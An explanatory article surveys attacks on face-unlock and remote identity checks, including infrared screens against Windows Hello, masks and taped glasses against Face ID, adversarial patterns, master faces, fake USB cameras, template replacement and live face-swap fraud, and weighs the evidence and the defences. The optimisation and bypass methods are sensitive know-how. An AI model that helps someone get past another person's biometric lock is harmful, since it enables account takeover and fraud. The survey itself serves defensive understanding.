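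The attacker still needed at least one infrared picture of the victim, which requires an infrared camera and suitable light, so the experiment does not show that someone can unlock a laptop using only pictures from social media. Images from other kinds of image-generating network did not unlock Windows Hello. The researchers expect that a larger training collection would remove the need for an infrared picture of the victim, but they have not demonstrated this.

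### Microsoft's response

Hu and colleagues reported the weakness to Microsoft, HP, Dell and Lenovo on 25 September 2024. The three computer makers left the solution to Microsoft, which confirmed the behaviour in January 2025 and released a fix on 8 April. INCIBE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-26644* (2025), lists its severity as medium, at 5.1 out of 10. An attacker has to show the fake to the computer's camera, so this method does not work over the internet.

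Windows already had an optional setting called enhanced anti-spoofing, which used the colour camera as well as the infrared one. The attack failed when this setting was on, because the modified screen showed no usable picture in visible light. Microsoft left the setting off by default. It makes sign-in slower, needs good lighting and prevents people from keeping a shutter closed over the colour camera.

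Microsoft's April fix requires a colour camera for every face sign-in. Windows Central's *Windows Hello face unlock no longer works in the dark* reports that the change, meant to block flat screens, also stops face sign-in from working in the dark.

The fix stops a display that works only in infrared. It is unclear whether it would stop a fake that produced suitable pictures for both cameras, and Hu and colleagues report no test of the updated software. They mention an earlier attack, Hua-pi, that combined colour, infrared and depth, but its infrared part was a still print and would fail Windows Hello's check for changes over time. They think a camera that measures depth, such as Apple's, would block their screen because the screen is flat, but they did not test one.

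### Bkav's mask and the iPhone X

A mask can reproduce both the appearance and the shape of a face, so a depth camera alone may not detect it. When Apple introduced Face ID in 2017, it said it had trained the system to reject masks, using ones made by Hollywood professionals. A week after the iPhone X went on sale, the Vietnamese security company Bkav released a video of a mask unlocking the phone.

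Bkav (2017) put the cost of the mask at about $150. The mask combined a 3D-printed shape with flat printed pictures of some features, including the eyes. The company later said it had taken nine or ten hours to get the phone to unlock. On 27 November, Bkav presented a second mask, which cost about $200 and had infrared pictures for eyes. In the new video, someone enrolled the owner's face with the phone's strictest security options on, and the mask then unlocked the phone immediately.

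Sceptics suspected that the first phone had learned the mask, as Face ID can do when someone enters the passcode after a near miss. Bkav replied that nobody had entered the passcode while making the mask. It added that the phone stayed locked when the mask was in a different position, which it considered unlikely if the phone had learned the mask. If the second video shows the whole sequence, it is better evidence, because the phone had no time to learn the mask between enrolment and the unlock.

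The limit of five failed matches would also hinder a thief, who would soon be asked for the passcode, while Bkav had hours to adjust its first mask. Asked about this, the company said that it had demonstrated a principle, not a practical theft. It compared the work with its attack on Samsung's iris scanner, which had taken two months to prepare and then, it said, worked on the first try. Such preparation requires a way to test the mask before using it on the victim's phone, but Bkav did not show that a mask perfected on one phone would open another phone enrolled with the same face.

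The company also did not publish a success rate or the number of people whose faces it had copied. It competed with Apple as a phone maker, but it had demonstrated attacks on laptop face recognition in 2008, before it made phones. It said that hidden cameras could capture the shape of a victim's face in a few seconds, but it did not make a mask that way. The videos are reasonable evidence that a mask could unlock an iPhone X under favourable conditions, but they do not show how often it would work or whether a thief could do it.

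Apple later acknowledged a weakness of this kind. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry, *CVE-2021-30863 Detail*, states that a three-dimensional replica of the owner might have been able to pass Face ID. Apple addressed the problem in iOS 15 by improving the models that detect fakes. TechRadar's *Apple says iOS 15 makes it harder for hackers to spoof your* credits the discovery to Wish Wu, a researcher at Ant-financial. The NVD entry does not mention Bkav, so it can't confirm the company's result, but it does show that Apple's original training with masks had not covered every convincing replica of a face.

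### The 2026 mask test

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *UiAs*, measured how often masks unlocked 12 commercial devices, three popular models from each of four manufacturers. After the legitimate user enrolled, another person put on a mask of that user's face and tried to unlock the device. Photographs and other flat fakes failed against all four manufacturers, but the masks succeeded against all of them.

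The first three columns below give the published results. The last gives the calculated chance of at least one success in five tries, assuming each try is independent.

| Manufacturer | Type of device | Success rate per try | Chance within five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Smartphone | 63.33% | 99.3% |
| B | Smartphone | 83.33% | more than 99.9% |
| C | Smartphone | 36.67% | 90% |
| D | Tablet | 73.33% | 99.9% |

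The average success rate was 64.17%. Even the lowest rate would give a thief a good chance of getting in before a five-try limit stopped them, though the chance is probably lower than it would be if each try were independent, because a mask that fails once may have a defect that makes it fail again. All four rates are far above the 7% that Android allows for its strongest class, but the researchers did not name the manufacturers or models, so readers can't tell whether any of the devices were claimed to belong to that class.

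Because the devices are unnamed, it is also unclear which sensors the masks fooled. The devices rejected flat fakes, so they had some protection that most of the phones in the Which? tests lacked. It could have come from a depth camera, or from software analysing an ordinary picture, as on recent Pixels. The results are therefore not evidence for or against Face ID or any other named system.

It is unclear how many attempts the percentages are based on. Chen and colleagues say they made 30 attempts on each device, which would mean 90 per manufacturer. But the four percentages match 19, 25, 11 and 22 successes out of 30. With 90 attempts that would be a coincidence, so the figures may come from 30 attempts per manufacturer. In that case, manufacturer C's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 54%, and manufacturer B's from about 66% to 93%. C still did better than B, but the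 order of the others is unclear.

An even more important limitation is that the paper describes only one mask made to copy a real person, one of the researchers. If the team used that mask throughout, the results show only how well one copy of one face worked, and another owner's face might be easier or harder to copy. Chen and colleagues also had a reason to choose a convincing mask, because they were proposing a new detector that uses radar and sound to recognise living skin.

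ArcFace, a face-matching network with no liveness check, accepted the masks as the owner in 95.61% of attempts. The lower rates on commercial devices may be due to liveness checks, stricter matching thresholds or both.

Each custom mask costs about $2,000, so the method makes little sense for stealing ordinary phones. It could be worth the money if the victim's phone held valuable secrets or access to a large account. The attacker may not need the victim to sit for a scan. Chen and colleagues note that modern software can reconstruct a face from several photographs on social media, though they don't say they made their own mask this way.

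Chen and colleagues cite two cases in which criminals used realistic masks to deceive people rather than to unlock phones. In one, a bank robber in the United States wore a mask that led to the arrest of an innocent person in 2010. In the other, a fraudster reportedly impersonated France's defence minister.

### Taped glasses and a sleeping owner

A sleeping owner's face has the right shape, the right appearance in infrared and real skin. It fails only Face ID's attention check, which requires open eyes looking at the phone. In 2019, researchers from the Chinese technology company Tencent showed a way around this check.

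Researchers found that when the user wore glasses, Face ID treated the eye area differently and relied on a flat image of it. They put tape on a pair of glasses to imitate the light and dark pattern of open eyes. The phone unlocked when a sleeping person had these glasses on, according to Biometric Update's *Researchers spoof FaceID biometric liveness detection with video injection and tape*.

The materials cost much less than a mask, but the attacker must put the glasses on the owner's face and hold up the phone without waking the owner. This makes the attack practical mainly for someone who lives with the victim, or against a victim who is drugged or otherwise unconscious. Biometric Update gives no success rate, so it's unclear how precisely the glasses had to fit.

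It is unclear whether Apple's fix in iOS 15 stops the glasses from working. The NVD record describes a three-dimensional model of the owner, while Tencent's method used the owner's real face and imitated only the eyes. Better detection of artificial faces would not necessarily stop this method, because almost everything the camera saw was real.

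## Patterns computed to mislead the face networks

A mask or photograph fools a face unlock by copying the owner's face. Attackers can also compute a pattern that makes the matching network misidentify the wearer as the owner, even if no person would. The attacker wears the pattern on something that covers only part of the face or head, such as glasses frames or the front of a hat.

Researchers call this *impersonation*. The opposite, *dodging*, stops a network from recognising the wearer. Dodging can defeat a surveillance camera but can't unlock a phone, which stays locked when it doesn't recognise a face. Impersonation is harder because it has to move the embedding close to one particular person's, while dodging only has to move it away from the wearer's.

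### What the computer optimises

Most of these attacks look for the pattern *δ* that makes a score of this general form as high as possible:

average over *r* of cos(*f*(*r*(*x* + *δ*)), *v*) − *λ* · *S*(*δ*).

Here *x* is a picture of the attacker, and *δ* changes it only inside the chosen region. The network *f* turns the result into an embedding, and *v* is the victim's embedding. Face unlock compares this same cosine similarity with its threshold. The computer adjusts the pattern slightly at each step, following the gradient.

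The attacker's embedding only has to be close enough to the victim's to unlock the phone. In the earlier three-number example, the owner's template was (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a stranger's embedding, (0, 0.6, 0.8), scored 0.48. A pattern that moved the stranger's embedding to (0.48, 0.64, 0.6) would raise the score to 0.80, enough to pass the stricter of the two thresholds.

Each *r* is a random change in pose, distance or lighting. Without the average, the search might produce a pattern that works only in the picture it started from. Suppose one pattern scores 0.95 from straight ahead but 0.60 from three other angles, while another scores 0.82 from all four angles. The second has the higher average and is the better choice for someone who can't hold their head still.

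The last term, *S*(*δ*), is a smoothness penalty that grows when neighbouring points in the pattern differ sharply. Printers and cameras blur fine detail, so a pattern that depended on it would stop working once printed. The number *λ* sets the weight given to smoothness relative to similarity. Some researchers instead limit the total size of the change.

### Printed glasses and a hat

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed a computed pattern on glasses frames that let the wearer pass as someone else. They optimised the pattern over a set of photographs of the attacker rather than just one. According to Zhang, Tondi and Barni (2019), in *Attacking CNN-based anti-spoofing face authentication in the physical domain*, this was the first demonstration that such an attack could work despite real-world tilts and misalignments.

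In 2019, Komkov and Petiushko introduced AdvHat, which put a pattern on a hat to mislead ArcFace. A flat print bends when someone wears it, so they approximated that curve when computing the pattern.

Both experiments were small. In *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) count ten physical tests for the glasses and three for the hat. They compared seven earlier attacks of this kind. Researchers had tried two of them, including the glasses, on commercial face recognition and one on commercial liveness detection, but none on both. Phones make both checks, so these results do not show that any of the patterns could have unlocked a phone.

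### Passing the liveness check as well

Liveness networks check a picture for traces left by a print or screen, such as distorted colours and reflections. An attacker can compute a change that hides these traces in a digital file, but new ones appear when a screen displays the file to the phone's camera.

Zhang and colleagues tried to compensate for the new traces in advance. They started with pictures of the victim, which the matching network was already likely to accept, and computed a change to mislead the liveness network. To compute it, they averaged over 2,000 randomly distorted versions of each picture. An attack succeeded only if their laboratory system detected a face, identified it as the victim's and accepted it as live. They tested the system with 160 altered pictures of nine people, shown on a monitor, and repeated the test using five standard methods that don't account for recapture.

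| Method | Fooled the liveness network as a digital file | Passed all three checks after display and recapture |
|---|---|---|
| Five standard methods | 77% to 100% | 9% to 42% |
| Zhang and colleagues, weaker change | 100% | 75% |
| Zhang and colleagues, stronger change | 100% | 82.5% |

The liveness network caused at least 92% of the remaining failures. With three tries per victim, the stronger change succeeded 97% of the time on average. The rate would have been 99.5% if each try had an independent 82.5% chance of success, but some victims were harder to impersonate than others. One person's pictures failed in 12 of 20 attempts.

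These conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers had full knowledge of the liveness network, which they had trained in the same room with the same screen. The system also matched each face to the closest enrolled person, so the altered picture didn't have to meet a phone's strict threshold.

*Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that needs only the liveness network's verdicts. The researchers lit a printed photograph of the victim with coloured light, using a computer search to choose the colour. More than 96% of these photographs fooled the liveness network, and 88% passed the whole system, which also checked image quality and identity. A camera that measures depth should reject the photograph because it is flat.

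Anyone standing nearby would notice the coloured light, but many entrances have no guard. In a survey by Cao and colleagues, people working in the industry said that cheap, visible attacks like this one worried them more than sophisticated, invisible ones.

### Why a pattern can work on another network

An attacker usually can't get a copy of the phone's network, so they have to compute the pattern on a substitute. The pattern may still work, because networks trained for the same task on similar photographs tend to rely on similar features of the face. But the pattern is also fitted to any quirks of the substitute that raise the score, and the phone's network may not share them.

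Working with digital pictures of 400 pairs of people, Yang and colleagues used one network to compute patterns covering the eyes and nose. They then tested these patterns on ArcFace and on a commercial recognition service.

| Type of pattern | Network used to compute it | ArcFace | Commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 100% | 53.25% | 13.25% |
| Flat, averaged over transformations | 100% | 72.5% | 43% |
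| Shaped like part of a face | 100% | 92% | 88.5% |

All three patterns fooled the original network every time, so testing on that network alone would not have shown the differences between them. Averaging helped even though nobody had printed or rephotographed these digital pictures. A pattern that still works after many distortions probably depends less on the quirks of one network.

For the third type, Yang and colleagues replaced the flat pattern with a *textured 3D mesh*, a computer model of part of a face with its own shape and colours. The computer could change only 224 numbers describing plausible faces, rather than move tens of thousands of points separately, so it had less room to exploit quirks in the face networks.

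Meshes also worked better when they started from the victim's face. In a separate comparison, these fooled the commercial service 84.75% of the time, compared with 45.25% for meshes that started as random noise. The finished mesh is therefore partly a copy of the victim's face, closer to a partial mask than to the abstract pattern on the 2016 glasses.

Patterns transfer much less well between networks that do different jobs. According to Zhang and colleagues, a pattern computed to fool a network for one task generally doesn't fool a network for another. An attacker facing separate networks for matching and liveness, as in Face ID, therefore has to fool both with one pattern.

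### Printed 3D patches on real devices

Yang and colleagues then 3D-printed the meshes and stuck them on volunteers' faces, testing 50 pairs of attacker and victim. On three commercial recognition services, the attackers' average similarity to their victims rose from 8–24% without the meshes to 75–84% with them. Four commercial liveness services each accepted between 41 and 48 of the 50 attackers.

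The researchers also tried the patches on two phones with colour and depth cameras, and on two access-control units that had infrared cameras as well. In 50 attempts on one device, 33 patches passed the matching check, and 23 of those also passed the liveness check. On the other three devices, attackers passed both checks in 6, 7 and 3 out of 10 attempts.

At least one phone unlocked, but Yang and colleagues don't name the manufacturers or say which figures belong to the phones. Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate, since 3 successes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The paper reports no physical test with a plain copy of the victim's eyes and nose, so it is unclear how much the optimisation added. In the 2026 test by Chen and colleagues, full masks that only copied a face unlocked devices in 64% of attempts.

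### Projected light and false depth

An attacker can also project a pattern onto a face instead of printing it. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) describes one such attack, ProjAttacker, which projects a computed mask onto the attacker's face. The paper also notes that physical attacks often require special equipment or a new calculation for each person.

A depth camera that projects dots could calculate a false shape if it detects extra light as its own dots. DepthFake (2023) used this weakness to make a flat photograph appear to have the depth of a face. It was tested on commercial face-authentication services and an access-control device, not on phones. *Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition* (2023) instead projected patterns onto real faces to mislead networks that recognise people from their measured 3D shape.

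These results do not show that projected light can fool Face ID. Face ID's device-specific dot pattern and random image order should make it harder to produce false dots that fit the real ones.

### Tests from 2026

*From Pixels to Reality* (2026) displayed computed patterns on an ordinary smartphone screen and found that they also worked on commercial face-recognition cameras whose networks the researchers could not inspect. This is evidence that such patterns still transfer to current products. But they were designed to dodge recognition, so the result doesn't show that someone could unlock another person's phone this way.

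Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, attempted impersonation using a picture of the victim's face instead of a computed pattern. They used a sheet of glass to reflect the picture over another person's face, a stage illusion known as Pepper's Ghost. They tested the combined image on five matching networks, with the threshold set so that 1 in 100 strangers would match. The networks accepted it as the victim in 0% to 7.26% of video frames. Android specifies a threshold of 1 in 50,000, which is 500 times stricter, so a phone would probably accept fewer frames.

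Their highest figure, 32.75%, needs even more caution. It comes from ArcFace with a threshold that would admit 1 in 20 strangers. Only 6.73% of frames matched the reflected person, while 25.34% matched a third person who was not in the picture. Matches with a third person would not help an attacker open one particular phone.

The liveness results are also weaker than they look, because the networks were failing before the researchers added the illusion. The researchers used photographs on a laptop screen in place of real attackers. Liveness detection should reject such photographs, but the three networks tested accepted 90% to 95% of frames with no reflection. They accepted about 80% to 96% of frames with a strong reflection. Fitzsimmons and Czajka used an iPhone only as an ordinary camera, without its depth sensor, and did not try to unlock it.

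### Master faces

The attacks so far aim at one known victim. A *master face* is a picture meant to match as many people as possible, so that an attacker could try it on a stranger's account without knowing what the stranger looks like. The idea depends on embeddings being unevenly spread. If many people's embeddings lie close together, a face in the middle of the crowd could be similar enough to all of them. For a threshold *t*, the search looks for the picture *x* that maximises

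the number of people *i* for whom the similarity between *f*(*x*) and *vᵢ* is at least *t*,

where *vᵢ* is person *i*'s embedding.

Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021), in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, used a network that generates realistic faces to search for master faces, which each match many people. After finding one, they removed the people it matched and searched for another to cover the rest. Together, nine faces matched between 40% and 60% of the 5,749 people in a standard collection, depending on the matching network, of which they tested three. For two of these networks, they set the threshold so that about 1 in 1,000 strangers would match. At that rate, nine random faces would match about 0.9% of people on average.

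However, for the nine-face result, the researchers used the same collection to find the master faces and to count their matches. The master faces may therefore be fitted to the people in it, and the result doesn't show how many other people they would match.

They also found that an embedding close to those of many faces doesn't necessarily produce a picture that matches them. For one network, nine points lay close enough to match about 92% of the collection, but when the researchers turned those points directly into pictures, the best picture matched only about 2%. *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022) later extended the method to newer networks and to 3D face recognition.

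*On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022) found that master faces worked poorly on people and networks outside the original search. It criticised earlier experiments for using older networks and testing too little across different collections. It also compared how many people a network could tell apart with how many a single master face could match. If the network separated people perfectly, the first number would be several orders of magnitude larger, so one master face would match only a negligible share of the population.

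Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, show that master faces can still give an attacker some advantage. Some organisations build their face recognition on a commercial service that anyone can pay to use. The researchers used similarity scores from such a service to learn how its embeddings were distributed, then made master faces to fit that distribution. This cost about $100 for Amazon's service.

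With Amazon's threshold set at 1 false match in 10,000, 30 random faces matched about 35 of 10,572 people (0.332%), while 30 of the new master faces matched about 110 (1.039%). Across all the settings tested on Amazon's service, master faces matched between 1.75 and 6.57 times as many people as random faces did. The largest ratio on any network was 9.5, on one with publicly available code. Some of these ratios are based on very few matches. In the test that produced the 1.75, for example, the master faces matched only one or two people on average.

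Paik and colleagues submitted digital files, so their master faces did not have to work through a camera or pass a liveness check. The method also requires similarity scores from the target's network, but a locked phone shows only whether it has opened. Paik and colleagues suggest that a commercial service could hinder the attack by adding random noise to its scores.

Master faces are a greater concern for a system that compares each visitor with everyone enrolled. If the chance of matching one person is *p*, the chance of matching at least one of *N* people is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, provided the matches are independent. With five tries at the same Amazon threshold, *p* was 0.055% for random faces and 0.158% for master faces. At an entrance with 500 enrolled employees and no liveness check, an intruder's chance of getting in would be about 24% with random faces and 55% with master faces.

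## Injected video and replaced face templates

A photograph or mask deceives a face unlock system through its camera. In an *injection attack*, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds false images into the system. The matching network may work perfectly, because the images show the owner's face, but they didn't come from a person in front of the device. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by replacing the stored template. The network then correctly finds that the face matches the template, but the template isn't the owner's.

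### The path from camera to decision

A face image can pass through five parts of a system before a network scores it:

camera → driver → operating system → app → server

The *driver* is the software that connects the camera to the operating system. Face unlock on a phone or laptop runs entirely on the device, but a bank that checks a new customer's face over the internet usually relies on the whole path from the camera to a server. In the last step, software compares the image with a stored template or, for a new customer, with the photograph on an identity document.

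| Point in the path | Assumption | How it can be false |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | The connected device is a real camera | Another device identifies itself as one |
| Driver | The images come from a physical sensor | Software registers itself as a camera |
| Operating system | An app that asks for the camera gets its images | An altered phone supplies other images |
| App | The provider's own app took the images | Someone has altered the app |
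| Server | The images came from the app | An attacker sent them directly |
| Stored template | The template shows the account's owner | Someone has replaced it |

An attacker needs only one of these assumptions to fail.

### A false camera on Windows

*Bypassing Windows Hello Without Masks or Plastic Surgery* (Tsarfati, 2023) describes how the security company CyberArk got past Windows Hello in 2021 with a USB device that identified itself as an infrared camera. Under the USB specification, a device describes itself to the computer, which has no way to check the description. Windows accepted the device and treated its images as pictures of the person at the keyboard.

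The device supplied genuine infrared images of the enrolled user. In one test, its colour images showed the cartoon character SpongeBob and the sign-in still succeeded, so Windows was relying only on the infrared images. CyberArk needed only one infrared picture of the victim's face.

Tsarfati compares the camera with a keyboard. An attacker with a false keyboard still needs the password, but a face is not secret, so a false camera can supply it. The infrared picture was harder to get. An attacker would have to photograph the victim with an infrared camera or convert a colour picture to infrared, and CyberArk did not test conversion thoroughly. Hu and colleagues later got conversion to work, but still needed at least one infrared picture of each victim.

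Microsoft's *KB5005478—Windows Hello CVE-2021-34466* (2021) states that the attack requires an enrolled user, physical possession of that user's computer, infrared images of the user, and a custom-built USB device. Nobody could carry it out over the internet. CyberArk had no evidence that anyone had used it, but thought a determined attacker might try it against someone like a journalist, an activist or an employee with valuable data.

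Microsoft released a fix on 13 July 2021, less than four months after CyberArk's report. Windows now accepts only trusted cameras for face sign-in, and it automatically trusts the camera a new user enrols with. People who had enrolled before the update had to enter their PIN once. An optional setting blocks every external camera. Microsoft suggests it for people who use an external camera and whose computers might be lost or stolen.

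The fix restricts which cameras Windows accepts but doesn't add a way to verify a camera's identity. In August 2021, CyberArk judged that an attacker could still get in by imitating an external camera the computer already trusted, but Tsarfati describes no test of this. If CyberArk is right, the remaining risk is mainly to people who sign in with an external camera.

### A template under another person's name

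In 2025, researchers Tillmann Osswald and Baptiste David of the German security company ERNW attacked the stored template instead, with funding from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). They enrolled two people in Windows Hello for Business on the same computer. One was a local administrator, who controls that computer, and the other had an account on the company network.

After the researchers altered the template database, the administrator and the other user could open each other's accounts with their own faces. According to Insinuator, ERNW's blog, an attacker could also decrypt someone's template or replace it with their own.

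The attacker must already have administrator rights on the computer. These are hard to get, and someone who has them can do a great deal of harm without touching the face data. The attack also lets them sign in as a colleague and reach company servers with that colleague's permissions.

Windows encrypts the template database, but it must be able to read the templates before it knows who is at the computer. The machine therefore stores everything needed to work out the key, and an administrator can get it. With a PIN, by contrast, the user enters it at each sign-in, so Windows can make the key depend on something that is not stored on the computer.

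Biometric Update's *Security researchers find biometrics vulnerability in Windows Hello for Business* mentions storing the biometric data in the Trusted Platform Module as a possible fix, but the researchers expected little benefit from this. The computer would still have to read the templates without supplying a secret, so an attacker who controlled the computer could read them too.

The only full solution, in their view, is to make the key depend on the user's face. This is difficult because a key has to be identical every time, and two pictures of the same face never give the same embedding. Researchers have worked on this problem for years, but using their methods would require redesigning much of Windows Hello.

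ERNW reported the weakness to Microsoft but suspected the company would not fix it. Microsoft had left similar problems unresolved and already offered a protection called Enhanced Sign-in Security.

### What Enhanced Sign-in Security protects

Enhanced Sign-in Security moves face matching into a part of memory isolated from the rest of Windows. Microsoft's *Windows Hello Enhanced Sign-in Security* explains that the *hypervisor*, a layer of software beneath the operating system, controls access to this memory. The camera writes images directly into the isolated memory. The matching software creates the templates there and encrypts them with keys that only the isolated part can use. After a match, the software authorises the Trusted Platform Module over a protected channel to use the key that signs the user in.

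This blocks both attacks. A fake USB camera can't supply the images, because the system doesn't support external cameras for face sign-in while the protection is on. An administrator can't get the template keys the way ERNW did, because ordinary Windows software can no longer access them. But if someone holds a fake in front of the genuine camera, its image still passes through the protected path, so liveness detection still has to catch it.

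The protection works only on computers with a suitable infrared camera, certain chipsets, and firmware and drivers that the manufacturer has prepared. Osswald said that computers without Intel chips may lack a secure camera sensor, according to Biometric Update. Microsoft turns the protection on by default on all Copilot+ PCs, its category of computers built to run AI software, but warns that some of them have no compatible built-in sensor.

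The protection may also be off on a computer that supports it. Microsoft lets users turn it off so that they can sign in with an external camera. On a shared computer, the lowest level of protection applies to everyone. A person with a desktop computer and a separate webcam therefore has to choose between face sign-in and the protection.

Microsoft supports some external fingerprint readers. Each has a certificate built in at the factory, which lets Windows confirm that the reader is genuine. The USB cameras of 2021 lacked this kind of proof.

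### Remote checks on the attacker's own device

Banks and other companies often verify new customers by comparing a selfie or live video with an identity document. The financial industry calls these checks *know your customer*, or KYC. They are more exposed to injection than a phone's face unlock because fraudsters can use their own phone or computer, alter it freely and practise before applying, whereas a thief has to defeat someone else's locked phone.

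One way to inject video is with a *virtual camera*, a program that other software recognises as a camera but that supplies whatever video its user chooses. People use virtual cameras legitimately for streaming and video calls. A fraudster can combine one with *live face swapping*, in which a neural network replaces the face in each frame but keeps the original movements and expressions.

The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) reviewed 17 face-swapping tools and eight tools for replacing a camera's images. All were widely discussed on criminal forums, Telegram or other social media between July 2024 and April 2025. Only five of the face-swapping tools could work in real time, and three of those could send their output to a virtual camera or similar tool. Six of the 17 preserved expressions well. These findings come from the toolmakers' own descriptions, so the tools may perform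 worse in practice.

Of the eight camera tools the reviewers examined more closely, four intercepted an app's request for the camera, three installed a virtual camera for the whole system, and one combined overlays with copies of the video stream. Most could not respond in time to random instructions such as a request to blink. Some got past checks that ran in a web browser, but they generally failed against apps that tested whether the device or software had been tampered with.

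The reviewers did not test the tools against every commercial product, and their collection ended in April 2025. The World Economic Forum expected face swaps to improve quickly, so the results may understate what criminals can do in late 2026.

In an earlier study, *Seeing is Living?* (2022), Li, Wang and colleagues tested commercial liveness services with deepfakes and found that most had no specific defence against them. Those with a defence could catch a high-quality fake but miss a poor one. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since both the services and the fakes have changed.

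### The arrest in Murcia

In August 2026, Spanish police announced the arrest of a man in Murcia who had allegedly used live face swapping to apply for digital certificates in other people's names. People in Spain use these certificates to prove their identity online and to sign documents with legal effect (SC Media, *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity*, 2026). Police believe he planned to use them for financial fraud.

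He allegedly made 38 attempts using the identities of more than 30 real people. According to Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA*, he appeared in video calls with a forged identity card while software changed his face to match the photograph on the card. He also used coloured household lights to imitate the card's holograms. During one call the software lagged, and the company's security staff saw his real face for about a second.

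Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026) notes that the police have not disclosed how many attempts succeeded. The glitch exposed the fraudster in one call, but the other 37 attempts did not necessarily succeed. The company had also reported a series of suspicious requests, so it was not relying only on someone noticing a glitch.

Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* describes the case as camera injection. The term doesn't appear in the police account, but it fits because the altered face must have replaced the webcam's original picture in the call. The forged card was a physical fake in front of a real camera, so the suspect had to get two kinds of deception past the same check.

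### Counting deepfake attempts

*Weaponized AI* (2026), by the security company Group-IB, contains one of the few detailed counts from a single institution. It reports 8,065 attempts to use AI-generated photographs in loan applications at a financial institution that Group-IB was helping. Group-IB identified 5,702 fraudulent accounts and 88 devices, 83 of which ran Android.

The white paper says the 8,065 attempts took place between January and August 2025, but it also places 1,618 of them between September and December 2024. If the total covers both periods, 6,447 attempts took place in 2025. Group-IB doesn't explain how the photographs entered the system, though Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud* calls the attempts injection attacks.

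Group-IB credits its own detection with disrupting the fraud. The number of new devices used for deepfakes fell from 64 in November 2024 to two in December, after it introduced new checks. But attempts rose from about 400 a month in late 2024 to at least 800 a month in 2025. Fraudsters may have made more attempts with each device, or the new checks may have caught attempts that would previously have gone uncounted. The figures don't show how many fakes went undetected.

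Percentages from companies that sell detection are even harder to interpret. iProov's *Industrialized AI deception drives 1,151% surge in iOS-targeted injection attacks* (2026) reports that injection attacks on Apple's mobile devices rose by 741% over 2025, to about 8.4 times as many. A rise from 10 attacks to 84 would give roughly that percentage, and so would a rise from 10,000 to 84,000.

Group-IB found sellers offering a deepfake photograph or video for $10 to $50, and live face-swapping software for $1,000 to $10,000. The number of usernames advertising deepfake services in the posts it collected rose from 15 in 2023 to 50 in 2024. The much higher price of live swapping suggests it is still harder to do well, which is consistent with the small number of real-time tools in the World Economic Forum's review.

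Criminals also collect real faces. GoldPickaxe, malware for iPhones and Android phones that became publicly known in February 2024, tricked people into recording videos of their faces and photographing their identity documents. A bank can't prevent this kind of theft by improving its face matching, because the stolen video shows the right person. A face-swapping program can also use the video to show that person making new movements.

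### Signed images and device checks

If the camera digitally signs its images, as Face ID's does, the software that receives them can detect substituted images. The signing key must stay inside the camera or another protected component, because anyone who obtained it could sign false images. A signature doesn't show whether the camera was looking at a face or a mask.

Remote checks usually have to work with many makes of phone and computer, so a bank can't rely on every camera to sign its images. It can instead use *device attestation*, in which a protected part of the phone signs a statement about the phone's condition and the running app, and the bank's server checks the signature. The server can then refuse an altered phone or an *emulator*, a program that imitates a phone on a computer.

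Attestation would hinder many of the tools in the World Economic Forum's review. Four of the eight camera tools required the user to remove the phone's built-in restrictions, and some of the others left traces that an app could find. But attestation covers only the device and the app, not the scene in front of the camera. A fraudster could still show a good deepfake on a screen to an unaltered phone, which would be a presentation attack instead of an injection attack.

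A web page can use fewer of these checks than a phone app because it can usually learn less about the device, as Haider notes in *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?* He works for a company that sells identity checks, but the World Economic Forum's reviewers also found browser checks easier to bypass. A fraudster can choose the browser, so a bank that accepts applications through both an app and a browser is only as well protected as its browser version.

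Protecting the images also doesn't protect the key that a successful match unlocks. In August 2026, SC Media reported that the researcher Dirk-jan Mollema had demonstrated malware using Windows Hello for Business keys without extracting them, learning the PIN or triggering a face check.

### Unpredictable challenges

A system can ask the user to turn their head, blink or smile, or it can flash colours on the screen and look for their reflection on the face. If the instructions are unpredictable, a video recorded in advance will probably show the wrong response. With *n* equally likely instructions and *k* of them in a row, the chance that a recording happens to match is

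(1/*n*)ᵏ.

For three instructions chosen from four movements, the chance of a match is 1 in 64. A fraudster with unlimited tries would still succeed before long. Over 38 tries, the number in the Murcia case, the chance of at least one match would be 1 − (63/64)³⁸, or about 45%. With a limit of three tries, it would be less than 5%. The provider therefore needs to limit attempts and recognise when the same person starts again under a new name.

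A live face swap can follow any instruction, because a real person makes the movement and the software changes only the face. The system has to look for delays and visual errors instead. Turning the head or changing the light can expose an edge around the swapped face, and processing can delay the response. The Murcia suspect's software failed in this way, but only for about a second.

Strict time limits can also exclude honest users who have an old phone or slow connection, or who need longer to understand or carry out an instruction. As face-swapping software gets faster, the difference in timing between a fake response and a slow genuine one will shrink, and providers will have to refuse more real customers to catch the same share of fakes.

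### Checks on the server

The server can examine the video it receives, which the applicant can't alter after sending. The World Economic Forum recommends looking for flicker, drifting edges and lips that don't match the sound. Compression often makes these faults easier to see. The Forum also recommends recording when each instruction appeared and how long the response took.

A server that links applications from the same device could also reveal patterns that no single video would show. Group-IB's case involved 88 devices and 5,702 accounts, or about 65 accounts per device if all the accounts came from those devices. Fraudsters try to hide such links by changing the device's apparent identity and internet address. Police in the Murcia case found more than 320 phone lines linked to 24 phones or other mobile devices.

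FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, lists the use of a third-party webcam plugin and a location that doesn't match the identity document as warning signs of fraud. It cautions that one such sign does not prove fraud. Most people who trigger a common warning sign may be honest, just as most malware alarms may be false.

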